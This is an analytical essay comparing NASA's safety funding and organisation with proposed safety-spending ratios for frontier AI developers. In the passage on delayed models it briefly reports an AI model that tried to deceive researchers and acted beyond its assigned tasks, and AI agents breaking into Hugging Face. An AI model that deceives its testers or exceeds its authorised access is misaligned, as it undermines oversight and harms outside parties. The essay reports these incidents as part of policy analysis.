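In July 1986, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. By the time the Shuttle flew again in 1988, NASA had added several hundred safety and quality staff and set up an anonymous hotline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can Effort Be Sustained?*. A more thorough review of the hardware also found 1,475 parts whose failure could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew, up from the 748 previously identified.

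Some of the new staff were on loan from other work, and a NASA risk committee warned that the agency couldn't keep up this level of effort between regular flights. NASA later added the independent software verification programme described earlier.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the new system in *Space Program Safety* (1990). NASA planned to spend over $500 million on safety, reliability and quality in fiscal 1990, about 4% of its $12.3 billion research and development budget. Most of this was for contractors to check their own products. The safety organisations at NASA's centres, which were supposed to provide independent oversight, received $124 million, or 1% of that budget.

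More than 90% of that $124 million came from the projects the centres' safety staff were checking, or from the headquarters offices in charge of those projects. The safety director at Johnson complained that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity". Johnson officials said the space station project had given them far too little money and refused a request for more, so they used other funds to run a "minimal" safety programme.

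GAO recommended that the headquarters safety office control safety funding, though it had found no case in which the existing system had made safety work less effective. Safety managers at the Goddard Space Flight Center said they had no trouble getting funds. NASA rejected the recommendation, arguing that project managers might take less responsibility for safety if another office paid for it.

### "Faster, better, cheaper"

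Daniel Goldin became NASA's Administrator in 1992 and asked staff how they could do everything "better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety". Under the resulting policy, NASA built smaller spacecraft and launched them more often, so each failure would cost less and engineers could apply what they learned to the next mission sooner.

The case for the policy rests on a simple formula:

average cost per success = cost of one mission ÷ chance that it succeeds

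Suppose a $1 billion mission has a 95% chance of success, and a $200 million mission has a 70% chance. The expensive mission costs $1.05 billion per success, and the cheap one costs $286 million. Five cheap missions cost as much as one expensive mission, and on average 3.5 of the five succeed. The chance that all five fail is 0.2%, compared with a 5% chance of losing the expensive one.

This works only if the missions fail independently. If the same overworked team prepares all five, one mistake can destroy several of them. The formula also leaves out how much science each spacecraft does, and it can't justify accepting more failures on crewed flights.

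The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), a panel that NASA appointed to review the policy's record, examined six missions run by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Three succeeded. Mars Global Surveyor mapped the planet from orbit, Pathfinder landed a small rover there in 1997, and Deep Space 1 tested an ion engine. The other three, Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and a pair of small probes called Deep Space 2, failed in 1999.

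### The 1999 Mars losses

Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999 and flew into the atmosphere instead of going into orbit. Its builder, Lockheed Martin, had supplied navigation data in English units, while JPL's navigators expected metric ones. The error had caused noticeable anomalies during the flight, but the navigation team was understaffed and undertrained and didn't find the cause. The team also missed a last chance to correct the course because it hadn't prepared for the manoeuvre.

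Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December. Its engines probably shut down about 40 metres above the ground, because the jolt of its legs unfolding had made sensors signal that it had already landed. Engineers had tested the landing system before launch with the sensors wired incorrectly, and they didn't repeat the test after fixing the wiring.

NASA had developed the two spacecraft as a single project, Mars '98. The next table compares its development costs with Pathfinder's, in 1999 dollars.

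| Development cost | Pathfinder | Share | Mars '98 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | $11m | 6% | $5m | 3% |
| Mission engineering and preparing for operations | $10m | 5% | $6m | 3% |
| Spacecraft | $134m | 68% | $133m | 71% |
| Science instruments | $14m | 7% | $37m | 20% |
| Rover | $25m | 13% | | |
| Other | $2m | 1% | $7m | 4% |
| Total | $196m | | $188m | |

Mars '98 had to deliver two spacecraft and about three times as much science as Pathfinder for slightly less money. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team estimated that the project was underfunded by at least 30%. The table has no line for testing, so the accounts don't show how much of the shortfall came out of safety work.

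The project had a fixed launch date, budget and set of scientific goals, and little choice of rocket, so when problems arose, managers could only accept more risk. JPL believed that NASA headquarters would not allow a cost increase, and it played down the risks partly because it feared losing business. Headquarters took this as agreement that the plan was achievable.

### Cost per success

The assessment team's figures, which exclude launch and operations, allow a rough calculation of the cost per success of the cheaper Mars missions. The figure for Mars Global Surveyor includes the value of equipment left over from an earlier mission.

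| Project | Development cost | Spacecraft that worked | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | $250m | 1 of 1 | $250m |
| Pathfinder | $196m | 1 of 1 | $196m |
| Mars '98 | $188m | 0 of 2 | |
| All three | $634m | 2 of 4 | $317m |

The older approach had a better success rate but cost much more. NASA's Viking missions reached Mars in 1976 with two orbiters and two landers, and all four worked. They cost about $1 billion at the time, or roughly $3 billion in 1999 dollars, which is $750 million per spacecraft. That total includes launch and operations, and the Vikings were larger and more ambitious than the later missions. Expensive missions could fail too. In 1993, NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, a traditional orbiter that cost several hundred million dollars, just before it reached Mars.

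So the cheaper missions probably cost less per working spacecraft, even after the 1999 losses. But NASA could have done better by cutting the Mars '98 budget less. If $188 million was 30% too little, Mars '98 needed about $270 million. With that budget, the three projects would have cost about $715 million. The cost per success would have been about $240 million if one of the two lost spacecraft had worked, and about $180 million if both had.

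Ed Weiler, a senior NASA official, told CBS News, "We found the boundary and we're stepping back from that boundary." The assessment team wanted to keep the policy, noting that new technology had caused none of the failures, but it objected to skipping tests and reviews.

Congressman Dana Rohrabacher called more money "the easy way out", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*. He had a point, since checking the units would have cost almost nothing. The 30% estimate also relies on hindsight. It uses Pathfinder as the model of a properly funded mission, but Pathfinder might have looked underfunded too if it had crashed.

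### Columbia and the Shuttle budget

On 1 February 2003, the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed years of tight budgets and schedule pressure among the organisational causes.

GAO reported that NASA had cut the Shuttle's total funding for fiscal 1992 to 1995 to 22% below its original projection of what the programme would need. The projection may have been too high, so this doesn't show that the programme was 22% short of money. In a 1996 survey for GAO's *Space Shuttle*, staff described a culture that encouraged people to discuss safety. According to congressional testimony published by SpaceNews, NASA stopped shrinking the Shuttle workforce in December 1999, more than three years before the Columbia accident.

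The board particularly criticised how NASA organised its safety staff, who still depended on the Shuttle programme for money. It recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funds and direct authority over all Shuttle safety staff. GAO had recommended much the same funding change 13 years earlier. *Organizational Structure* records that the board also wanted an independent technical authority to control the Shuttle's requirements and any exceptions to them.

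### Starliner and the 2025 staff cuts

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time. Several thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and its commander briefly lost control. The capsule docked, but NASA sent it home empty, and the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025. A member of NASA's safety advisory panel said the failure could have killed the crew if some control had not been recovered, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

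NASA didn't classify the Starliner flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category, until February 2026, about 20 months later (Administrator's letter to staff, published by NASASpaceflight, 2026). Administrator Jared Isaacman said NASA had let its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts influence its decisions (Chemical Facility Security News, *NASA Releases Starliner CFT Investigation Report*, 2026).

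The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a 1967 fire killed three Apollo astronauts, published its latest annual report the same month. According to NASA's summary, the panel recommended that NASA declare mishaps promptly and reconsider the plan for Artemis III, a Moon programme mission, to balance the risks better. The panel also warned that budget cuts would shrink NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, and that buying flights as a commercial service makes it less clear who is responsible for safety, SpaceQ reported.

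Isaacman told GAO that more than 4,000 civil servants left NASA in 2025 (NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon*). According to Legis1, 25 of NASA's 36 major projects reported effects from the staffing cuts. Yet GAO's *NASA* (2026) found that most projects in development had no new delays or cost overruns. These figures don't show how many safety staff left, and a project can stay on schedule by doing fewer tests.

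NASA has resumed hiring and plans to convert some contractor jobs into government jobs. Converting those jobs could raise its count of safety staff without adding any safety work, the reverse of what happened when it handed work to contractors before Challenger.

### What independence adds

For safety staff to stop a dangerous launch, they have to notice the fault, report it to someone with the power to act, and persuade that person. For example, if they have a 60% chance of noticing the fault, then a 50% chance of reporting it, and then a 50% chance of persuading that person, they have a 15% chance of stopping the launch.

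| Change | Notice the fault | Report it | Persuade the manager | Stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Twice as many staff | 84% | 50% | 50% | 21% |
| Independent staff | 60% | 90% | 50% | 27% |
| Independent staff who know the hardware less well | 40% | 90% | 50% | 18% |

In this invented example, making safety staff independent helps more than doubling their number, because people whose budgets and careers don't depend on the project are more willing to report bad news. A headcount would show only the change in the second row. The last row shows the risk of separating safety staff from the engineers they check. Before Challenger, Johnson had many safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's boosters.

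Independence alone doesn't change the third step. Headquarters managers heard about the damaged seals in 1985 and kept the shuttle flying. The House committee therefore wanted the head of the new safety office to have the power to stop a launch, and to halt all mission planning if necessary.

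## Safety ratios proposed for AI developers

Several researchers and one AI company have proposed that frontier AI developers devote a fixed share of their resources to safety. The proposals range from 5% to about half, but they measure different resources. Outsiders have only rough estimates of what developers spend now. mxschons cites unnamed industry insiders who put the share in the low single digits, and Olson (2026) relies on an approximate staff count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

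### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" over the next four years. Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI gave no reason for choosing 20%. The pledge didn't cover the work other teams were already doing to prevent misuse and make existing products safer.

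The words "to date" meant that the percentage applied only to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If it had 100,000 chips then and doubled the number every year, an allocation of 20,000 chips would be 20% of its compute in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth.

Even that reading may be too generous. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to 20%. One of them said OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% in each of the first three and most of the total in the last. Managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people, in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders had resigned.

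The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

### One third of research budgets

The best-known proposal is that major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made it in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), three months after OpenAI's pledge and a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain, as reported in Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023). *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024 with the same fraction.

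Neither version compares AI developers' safety spending with another industry's. Bengio and colleagues mention pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy as fields where government oversight reduces risk. In *Science* they add that aviation, medical device and defence software companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. The only reference they give for the one-third figure in *Science* is a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety.

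They argue that safety research is neglected, citing estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They also argue that bigger models won't solve problems such as detecting when an AI system is deceiving its testers, so progress needs dedicated research. Because few people have worked on these problems, more research may achieve a lot. This is a good case for spending more, but it doesn't show why the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half.

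They describe a third of the budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", meaning work that makes models more powerful. If the other two-thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get half as much as capabilities. Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*.

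The definition of safety also changed between the two versions. The first listed five research areas, including making models reliable in unfamiliar situations and understanding how they reach decisions. The *Science* version listed nine, and the additions included work on bias and on society's defences against AI misuse. A company could therefore count more of its existing work towards the same third. Neither version specifies whether the budget includes the cost of training a model for release, which could change the required amount by billions of dollars.

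A week after the first version, the International Dialogues on AI Safety published a statement asking leading developers to devote at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety. It also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion (IDAIS, 2023). The statement isn't independent support for the number, because all four people who convened the meeting had signed the earlier paper. They were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

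### The comparison with drugs and airliners

mxschons does use other industries as evidence. The essay's claim that 50–90% of drug development spending goes to safety and quality comes with a breakdown for a drug that costs $1 billion to bring to approval.

| Cost | Amount | What it covers besides safety |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | $335m | Testing whether the drug works |
| Failed candidates | $330m | Drugs abandoned because they didn't work |
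| Preclinical work | $225m | Developing the drug and making small batches |
| Quality work in manufacturing | $66m | Little else |
| Other manufacturing and process development | $34m | All of it |

The amounts add up to $990 million. Counting the first four rows as safety gives a safety share of 97%, and leaving out failed candidates lowers it to 63%. Clinical trials and manufacturing quality alone come to 41%. mxschons doesn't show which definitions produce 50% or 90%. The safety share of the drug budget examined earlier ranged from 11% to 98%, depending mainly on whether trials counted as safety.

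Some of the amounts are also hard to reconcile. mxschons multiplies the average number of trials in each phase by their average cost and gets $155 million, less than half the $335 million in the breakdown. The cost of capital could explain most of the $180 million gap, since at 50%, the top of the essay's range, it would account for about $168 million.

The evidence on airliners is weaker. mxschons suggests a ratio of about 1:1 of testing and quality assurance to manufacturing, but describes the investigation as brief and says the ratio needs a closer look. The same passage gives the cost of developing an airliner as more than $10 billion and the cost of testing and certification as hundreds of millions, less than a tenth as much. Safety work in the rest of the design process could make up the difference, but the essay gives no figures for it, and aircraft makers don't publish any.

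mxschons doesn't ask AI developers to match drug companies. The essay proposes a minimum ratio of "1:10 (training costs to assurance measures)". Read literally, that means spending ten times as much on assurance as on training. But mxschons adds that the ratio falls short of both the one-third proposal and OpenAI's 20%, so the intended meaning must be the reverse, a tenth of the training cost. Assurance would then be about 9% of the two combined.

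Elsewhere, the essay works out how much testing a particular safety claim would need. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 skilled, well-funded teams could get dangerous help from its model. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 independent teams would all fail is

(1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 5%

So about 3,000 failed attempts would be enough. mxschons budgets $1 million for each team, roughly 1% of the cost of training a model, for a total of $3 billion. That is 30 times the cost of training and 300 times what the essay's minimum ratio would provide. Testing against amateurs would be much cheaper. The company Lakera has run more than a million sessions of an online game in which players tried to trick an AI system.

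The $3 billion is a rough figure, and real attackers may not resemble the teams a company can hire. But the calculation starts from the evidence a developer needs, and it shows that the 9% has little to do with that evidence.

### The Centre for Future Generations

*We have no science of safe AI*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, claims in its summary that safety investment in drugs and nuclear power often exceeds investment in performance, but the summary gives no source. In the full report, the Centre puts safety at about 90% of drug research and development and links to mxschons's essay, which gives a range of 50–90%. For nuclear power, the Centre cites no source and writes only that the industry "is often thought to" invest a similar proportion. It acknowledges that companies usually don't publish such breakdowns.

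The earlier nuclear figures don't support the claim. Even the highest estimate put the regulatory burden at about 13% of American plants' generating cost, and safety, security and compliance staff made up only a quarter of the workforce at a typical one-reactor plant. A broader count that included containment buildings and backup cooling would be higher, but no source shows it would exceed half. The claim fits government research better, since all federal spending on light-water reactor research between 1966 and 1976 went to safety.

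The Centre says that aerospace, aviation and car companies spend "up to half" of their budgets on safety. It cites more specific estimates for software, which are that verification and validation take 30–50% of development costs, that all assurance work takes 50–75%, and that verifying critical aircraft software costs seven times as much as developing it, or 88% of the total. The seL4 project, where proof took 75–90% of the effort, shows that shares this high are possible. But the 50–75% estimate includes ordinary debugging, which a company would have to do even for software that poses no hazard.

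In a chart in the report, the Centre states that drug companies spend 45 times as much on safety as AI companies. It divided 90% by 2% to get this number. The 90% is a share of company spending, while the 2% is an estimate of safety's share of published AI research, including work by universities. Even if both were shares of spending, dividing them would compare how highly companies prioritize safety, not how much money they spend on it. Using the bottom of mxschons's range would give a multiple of 25.

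The report also compares commercial spending on more powerful AI with philanthropic spending on safety, a ratio of $250 to $1. This excludes AI companies' own spending on safety.

### Minimum shares of compute

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow the most advanced AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with draft rules for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*. One option would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

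The purpose is to slow capability research while letting companies keep earning money. The group offers the percentages as examples and doesn't base them on spending in other industries. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted the money or used it to improve capabilities. The government would raise the minimum if the safety research proved useful. The group also recommends testing a minimum of 5–20% now.

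Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects are both. The Centre for Future Generations cites a study that found that about half of the usual safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. The AI Futures Project, inspired by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

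The 25% is a share of all of a company's compute. Only 30% would remain after serving customers, so safety would take 83% of the compute available for research, far more than one third.

It could also require a developer to shift much of its compute spending towards serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier developer's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A company like that would have to raise the customers' share from at most 27% to 70%.

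Gan studies whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The model's developer starts with 50% of its compute on capabilities, 45% on customers and 5% on safety. Taking all the extra compute from customers is better if they would get more than 63.5% of the developer's compute once capability research is finished. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, doing extra safety research early with compute taken from customers lowers the chance to 51%. The 5% starting share is an assumption, and the probabilities follow from assumptions about the danger and how well safety research works.

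Other recent proposals set no ratio. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends encouraging companies to move resources from dangerous automated research into safety or wider use of existing AI once the research passes a risk threshold. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton argued in October 2026 for an approval process like the one for new drugs, in which developers would have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The AI Futures Project itself would prefer a limit on each company's estimated risk to a compute minimum, if assessors could measure that risk well enough.

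### What the ratios would cost one company

The table shows what each proposal would require of an imaginary AI developer that spends $10 billion a year, if its other spending stayed the same. The company spends $4 billion on compute for serving customers, $4 billion on compute for research (including $1 billion to train its newest model), and $2 billion on research staff.

| Proposal | Share | Divided by | Yearly amount |
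|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Hinton's earlier ratio | 50% | Research budget | $3bn |
| One-third proposal | 33% | Research budget | $2bn |
| AI Futures Project, later minimum | 25% | All compute | $2bn |
| OpenAI's pledge, read as 20% each year | 20% | Compute at the time of the pledge | $1.6bn |
| OpenAI's pledge, read as 5% each year | 5% | Compute at the time of the pledge | $400m |
| AI Futures Project, starting minimum | 5% | All compute | $400m |
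| mxschons's minimum | 10% | Cost of training | $100m |

The 10% minimum costs a quarter as much as the 5% ones because training is a small part of this company's compute. Growth would also affect the amounts differently. If the company tripled the compute that serves customers without changing its research budget, the one-third proposal would still require $2 billion, while 25% of compute would rise to $4 billion. The amount under OpenAI's pledge wouldn't change.

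## Whether an industry ratio can serve as a target for AI developers

One argument for holding AI developers to another industry's ratio is that they could learn from that industry's experience without waiting for a disaster of their own. Makers of drugs, reactors and aircraft learned what assurance costs largely through disasters. A poisonous medicine led Congress to require evidence of safety for new drugs, and American reactor owners spent billions on additional equipment after Fukushima.

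The ratio doesn't have to be exact to show a large gap. About a quarter of the staff at a one-reactor nuclear plant work in safety, security and compliance, and most of the effort on the seL4 kernel went into proving it correct. If AI developers put only 2% or 3% of their resources into safety, the gap would still be large even with each of these figures off by half.

A simple number is also easy to demand, and a minimum share makes cuts harder to hide. BP halved the training budget at Texas City, and the Atomic Energy Commission moved safety money to its breeder reactor. AI developers face similar temptations to cut or divert safety money. Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on scaling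 AI over five years. If safety received a fixed share of spending, its budget would grow as total spending grew.

These are good reasons to ask why the gap exists, but copying the number needs stronger justification. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, found that such comparisons can supply useful concepts and warnings even when the two fields differ a lot. Transferring a policy directly requires the fields to be much more alike. AI differs from the older industries in at least five ways that affect a spending ratio.

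### Computing dominates AI budgets

Suppose an AI developer spends $10 billion a year. Computing for customers costs $4 billion, computing for research costs $5 billion, and 1,000 research staff cost $1 billion. The safety team has 200 of those staff and uses almost no computing.

| What the safety team is compared with | Safety team | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 200 people | 1,000 people | 20% |
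| Research budget, including computing | $200m | $6bn | 3.3% |
| All spending | $200m | $10bn | 2% |

The company could say that a fifth of its researchers work on safety, and a critic could say that 2% of its spending goes to safety. If the price of computing halved and the company bought as much of it as before, the 2% would rise to 3.6%, although the safety team would be doing the same work.

Comparing staff with staff and ignoring computing removes the distortion, but it can hide a shortage of chips, which researchers need to run experiments on large models. OpenAI's Superalignment team had trouble getting them. If the imaginary team also received a fifth of the research computing, its budget would be $1.2 billion, or 20% of the research budget and 12% of all spending. A sensible target would therefore need separate figures for people and research computing, and the computing figure can't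 be set from staffing figures at nuclear plants or banks.

### Knowing which tests predict harm

Aircraft software developers know what kinds of mistakes a coverage test can reveal, and drug companies can calculate how many patients they need to detect an effect of a given size. AI developers know much less about which test results predict harm after release. Mills reports that newer models reveal less about how they reach their answers, and that thousands of partly autonomous AI agents would be extremely hard to audit in real time. A developer could therefore double its safety share by spending more on weak tests and still learn very little from them.

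Supporters of a ratio can reply that ignorance is a reason to spend more. The open questions about emergency reactor cooling, for example, turned out to be resolvable with money and effort. This is a strong argument for research, but it makes the research budget of a young industry a better comparison for AI developers than the compliance budget of a mature one, which mostly pays people to apply methods that already work.

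Those methods can also change quickly. AI has made formal verification much cheaper, so a ratio that suits software today could be wrong in a few years.

### Binding rules and voluntary targets

In nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that their products meet the standard. How large a share a drug company spends on safety therefore depends largely on what it must prove. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* contrasts these industries with AI, where companies mainly govern themselves. A voluntary target for AI developers would set how much they spend on safety but not what they have to prove, and they could meet it by relabelling existing work as safety.

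A government could make the ratio compulsory, as China does with its work-safety funds. But China's rates vary with a company's industry and revenue, so no single percentage applies to every company.

Voluntary standards can matter in court too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American judges consider what was reasonable as well as what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court found fault with a tugboat that had no working radio receiver, although this was common practice, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that spent the industry's usual share on safety could still be negligent if it skipped a cheap and useful test.

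AI companies may also have their own reasons to agree on a standard. Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that an accident at one company could hurt the others, and points to the nuclear industry's success in regulating itself. But American reactor owners did this under a government regulator that could shut down their plants.

### Harm to outsiders

People harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model involved, so they have no influence over its developer as customers. Kierans and colleagues warn that an AI system with access to critical infrastructure could cause more damage than any industry could pay for. Developers could then be judgment-proof, with too little at stake to take enough care.

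Competition makes this worse. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes the economist Charles Jones comparing AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that the danger will remain if it slows down alone, so it might as well keep racing.

This difference suggests that another industry's ratio could be too low for AI. Nuclear power partly shares the problem, which is one reason its safety doesn't depend on liability alone. But knowing that the potential harm is greater isn't enough to determine how far to raise a ratio, since at the hypothetical fuel depot, ten times the harm justified only five times the spending.

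### Work that makes a model both safer and more capable

Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can prevent harmful mistakes and make the model more useful to customers, so a developer could meet much of a safety target with work it would have done anyway.

Other industries also have costs that are only partly for safety, such as Phase 3 drug trials, which test efficacy as well. Regulators could set an accounting rule, such as counting half the cost of any such project as safety spending.

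Accounting rules can't solve the whole problem, though, because making an AI model more capable can also make it more dangerous. Drug development differs in this respect, since proving that a drug works doesn't make it more poisonous. An AI developer could spend a third of its research budget on projects that combine safety and capability work and end up with a riskier model.

### Delays and abandoned models

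In Sertkaya and colleagues' study, counting failed drugs and the cost of capital raises the estimated cost of an approved drug from $173 million to $879 million. The ratios proposed for AI developers don't count comparable costs as safety spending, although those costs can be large.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model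 to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, so dropping the release probably lost it substantial sales.

Suppose the imaginary developer with the $200 million safety team shelves a model that cost $1.5 billion to develop. Counting that cost as safety spending would raise its safety share from 2% of all spending to 17%. But some of the $1.5 billion isn't lost, because engineers can reuse data and methods in the next model. Counting the full cost would also reward failure, since a rival that built a safe model at the first attempt would report a much lower share.

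Pauses raise the same problem. Seetharaman reported in September that OpenAI stopped much of its model development for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the imaginary developer, two weeks of the research budget would be about $230 million, more than the safety team costs in a year. A pause would waste only part of that, since staff and chips can do other work. OpenAI had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, expanded its safety tests and paused some internal activities because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

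Anyone who compares AI with the high drug figures should therefore either add the cost of delays to the AI figures or remove it from the drug figures. Removing it is easier, because companies rarely publish what a delay cost them.

### Jones's estimate from the value of life

Economists can also start from the danger and work out how much spending it justifies. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does this for the risk that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000.

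How much to spend also depends on whether the money would reduce the risk. Jones's main formula is

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of national income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk itself. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η is the effectiveness of spending, defined as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the formula gives an s of 1.8%.

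For a fuller estimate, Jones assumes that a 1% risk arrives after ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline places no value on future generations. The table shows how the best yearly spending changes as each assumption is changed separately.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
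| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, mostly where the risk was small or hard to reduce. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs. Gilson puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

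These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the cost of all ten years is counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline yields only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero.

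The method can still justify heavy spending if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the corrected calculation gives about 8% of GDP a year. The result therefore depends mainly on the size of the risk and how far spending would reduce it, and nobody knows either well.

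Impatient_Longtermist (2025) uses Jones's results to argue in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that safety needs over a thousand times more money. That claim has the same problem. Jones also calculates what a whole country should spend, which could include public research and lost output as well as company budgets. Jones doesn't give a share for one developer, but does raise the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

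### What the market would pay for

Companies have commercial reasons to prevent some kinds of harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Those businesses might be travel agencies that use the model in customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

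Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for more safety training. In the model, an agency's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b ÷ n^β

If training were perfect, the cost would equal *a*. The rest of the cost comes from accidents and shrinks as the amount of safety training data, *n*, grows. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the accident cost, so each further halving takes more data than the one before.

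The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Suppose extra training would cost $10 million and save each of five agencies $3 million. If bargaining gives the supplier only half of the $15 million total saving, it has no reason to spend the $10 million. Competing agencies, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise their combined profits. An agency with lower costs can win business from its rivals, which benefits that agency more than the industry.

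In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment. A very strict minimum also cuts profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model applies only to everyday errors. Its results suggest that market pressure will lead businesses to fund some safety work, especially those close to the customer, and that a single ratio for suppliers and users would not reflect their different incentives.

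### Taking computing from customers or research

A developer that must spend more on safety has to take the resources from something else. Gan models a company that would take 18 months at full speed to progress from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. The company's computing capacity doubles every six months. In the model, halving the share of computing used for capability research slows progress to about 71% of its previous pace.

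Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. It also prolongs exposure to the dangers of each level and makes customers wait for better models. Taking computing from customers avoids the delay but gives them less service in the meantime. Gan limits their loss to 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

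Within that limit, moving computing from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario than the earlier one, where the chance was 75%. If customers can give up three times as much service, taking any further computing from capability research becomes less of a sacrifice than taking it from customers. These probabilities follow from the scenario's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

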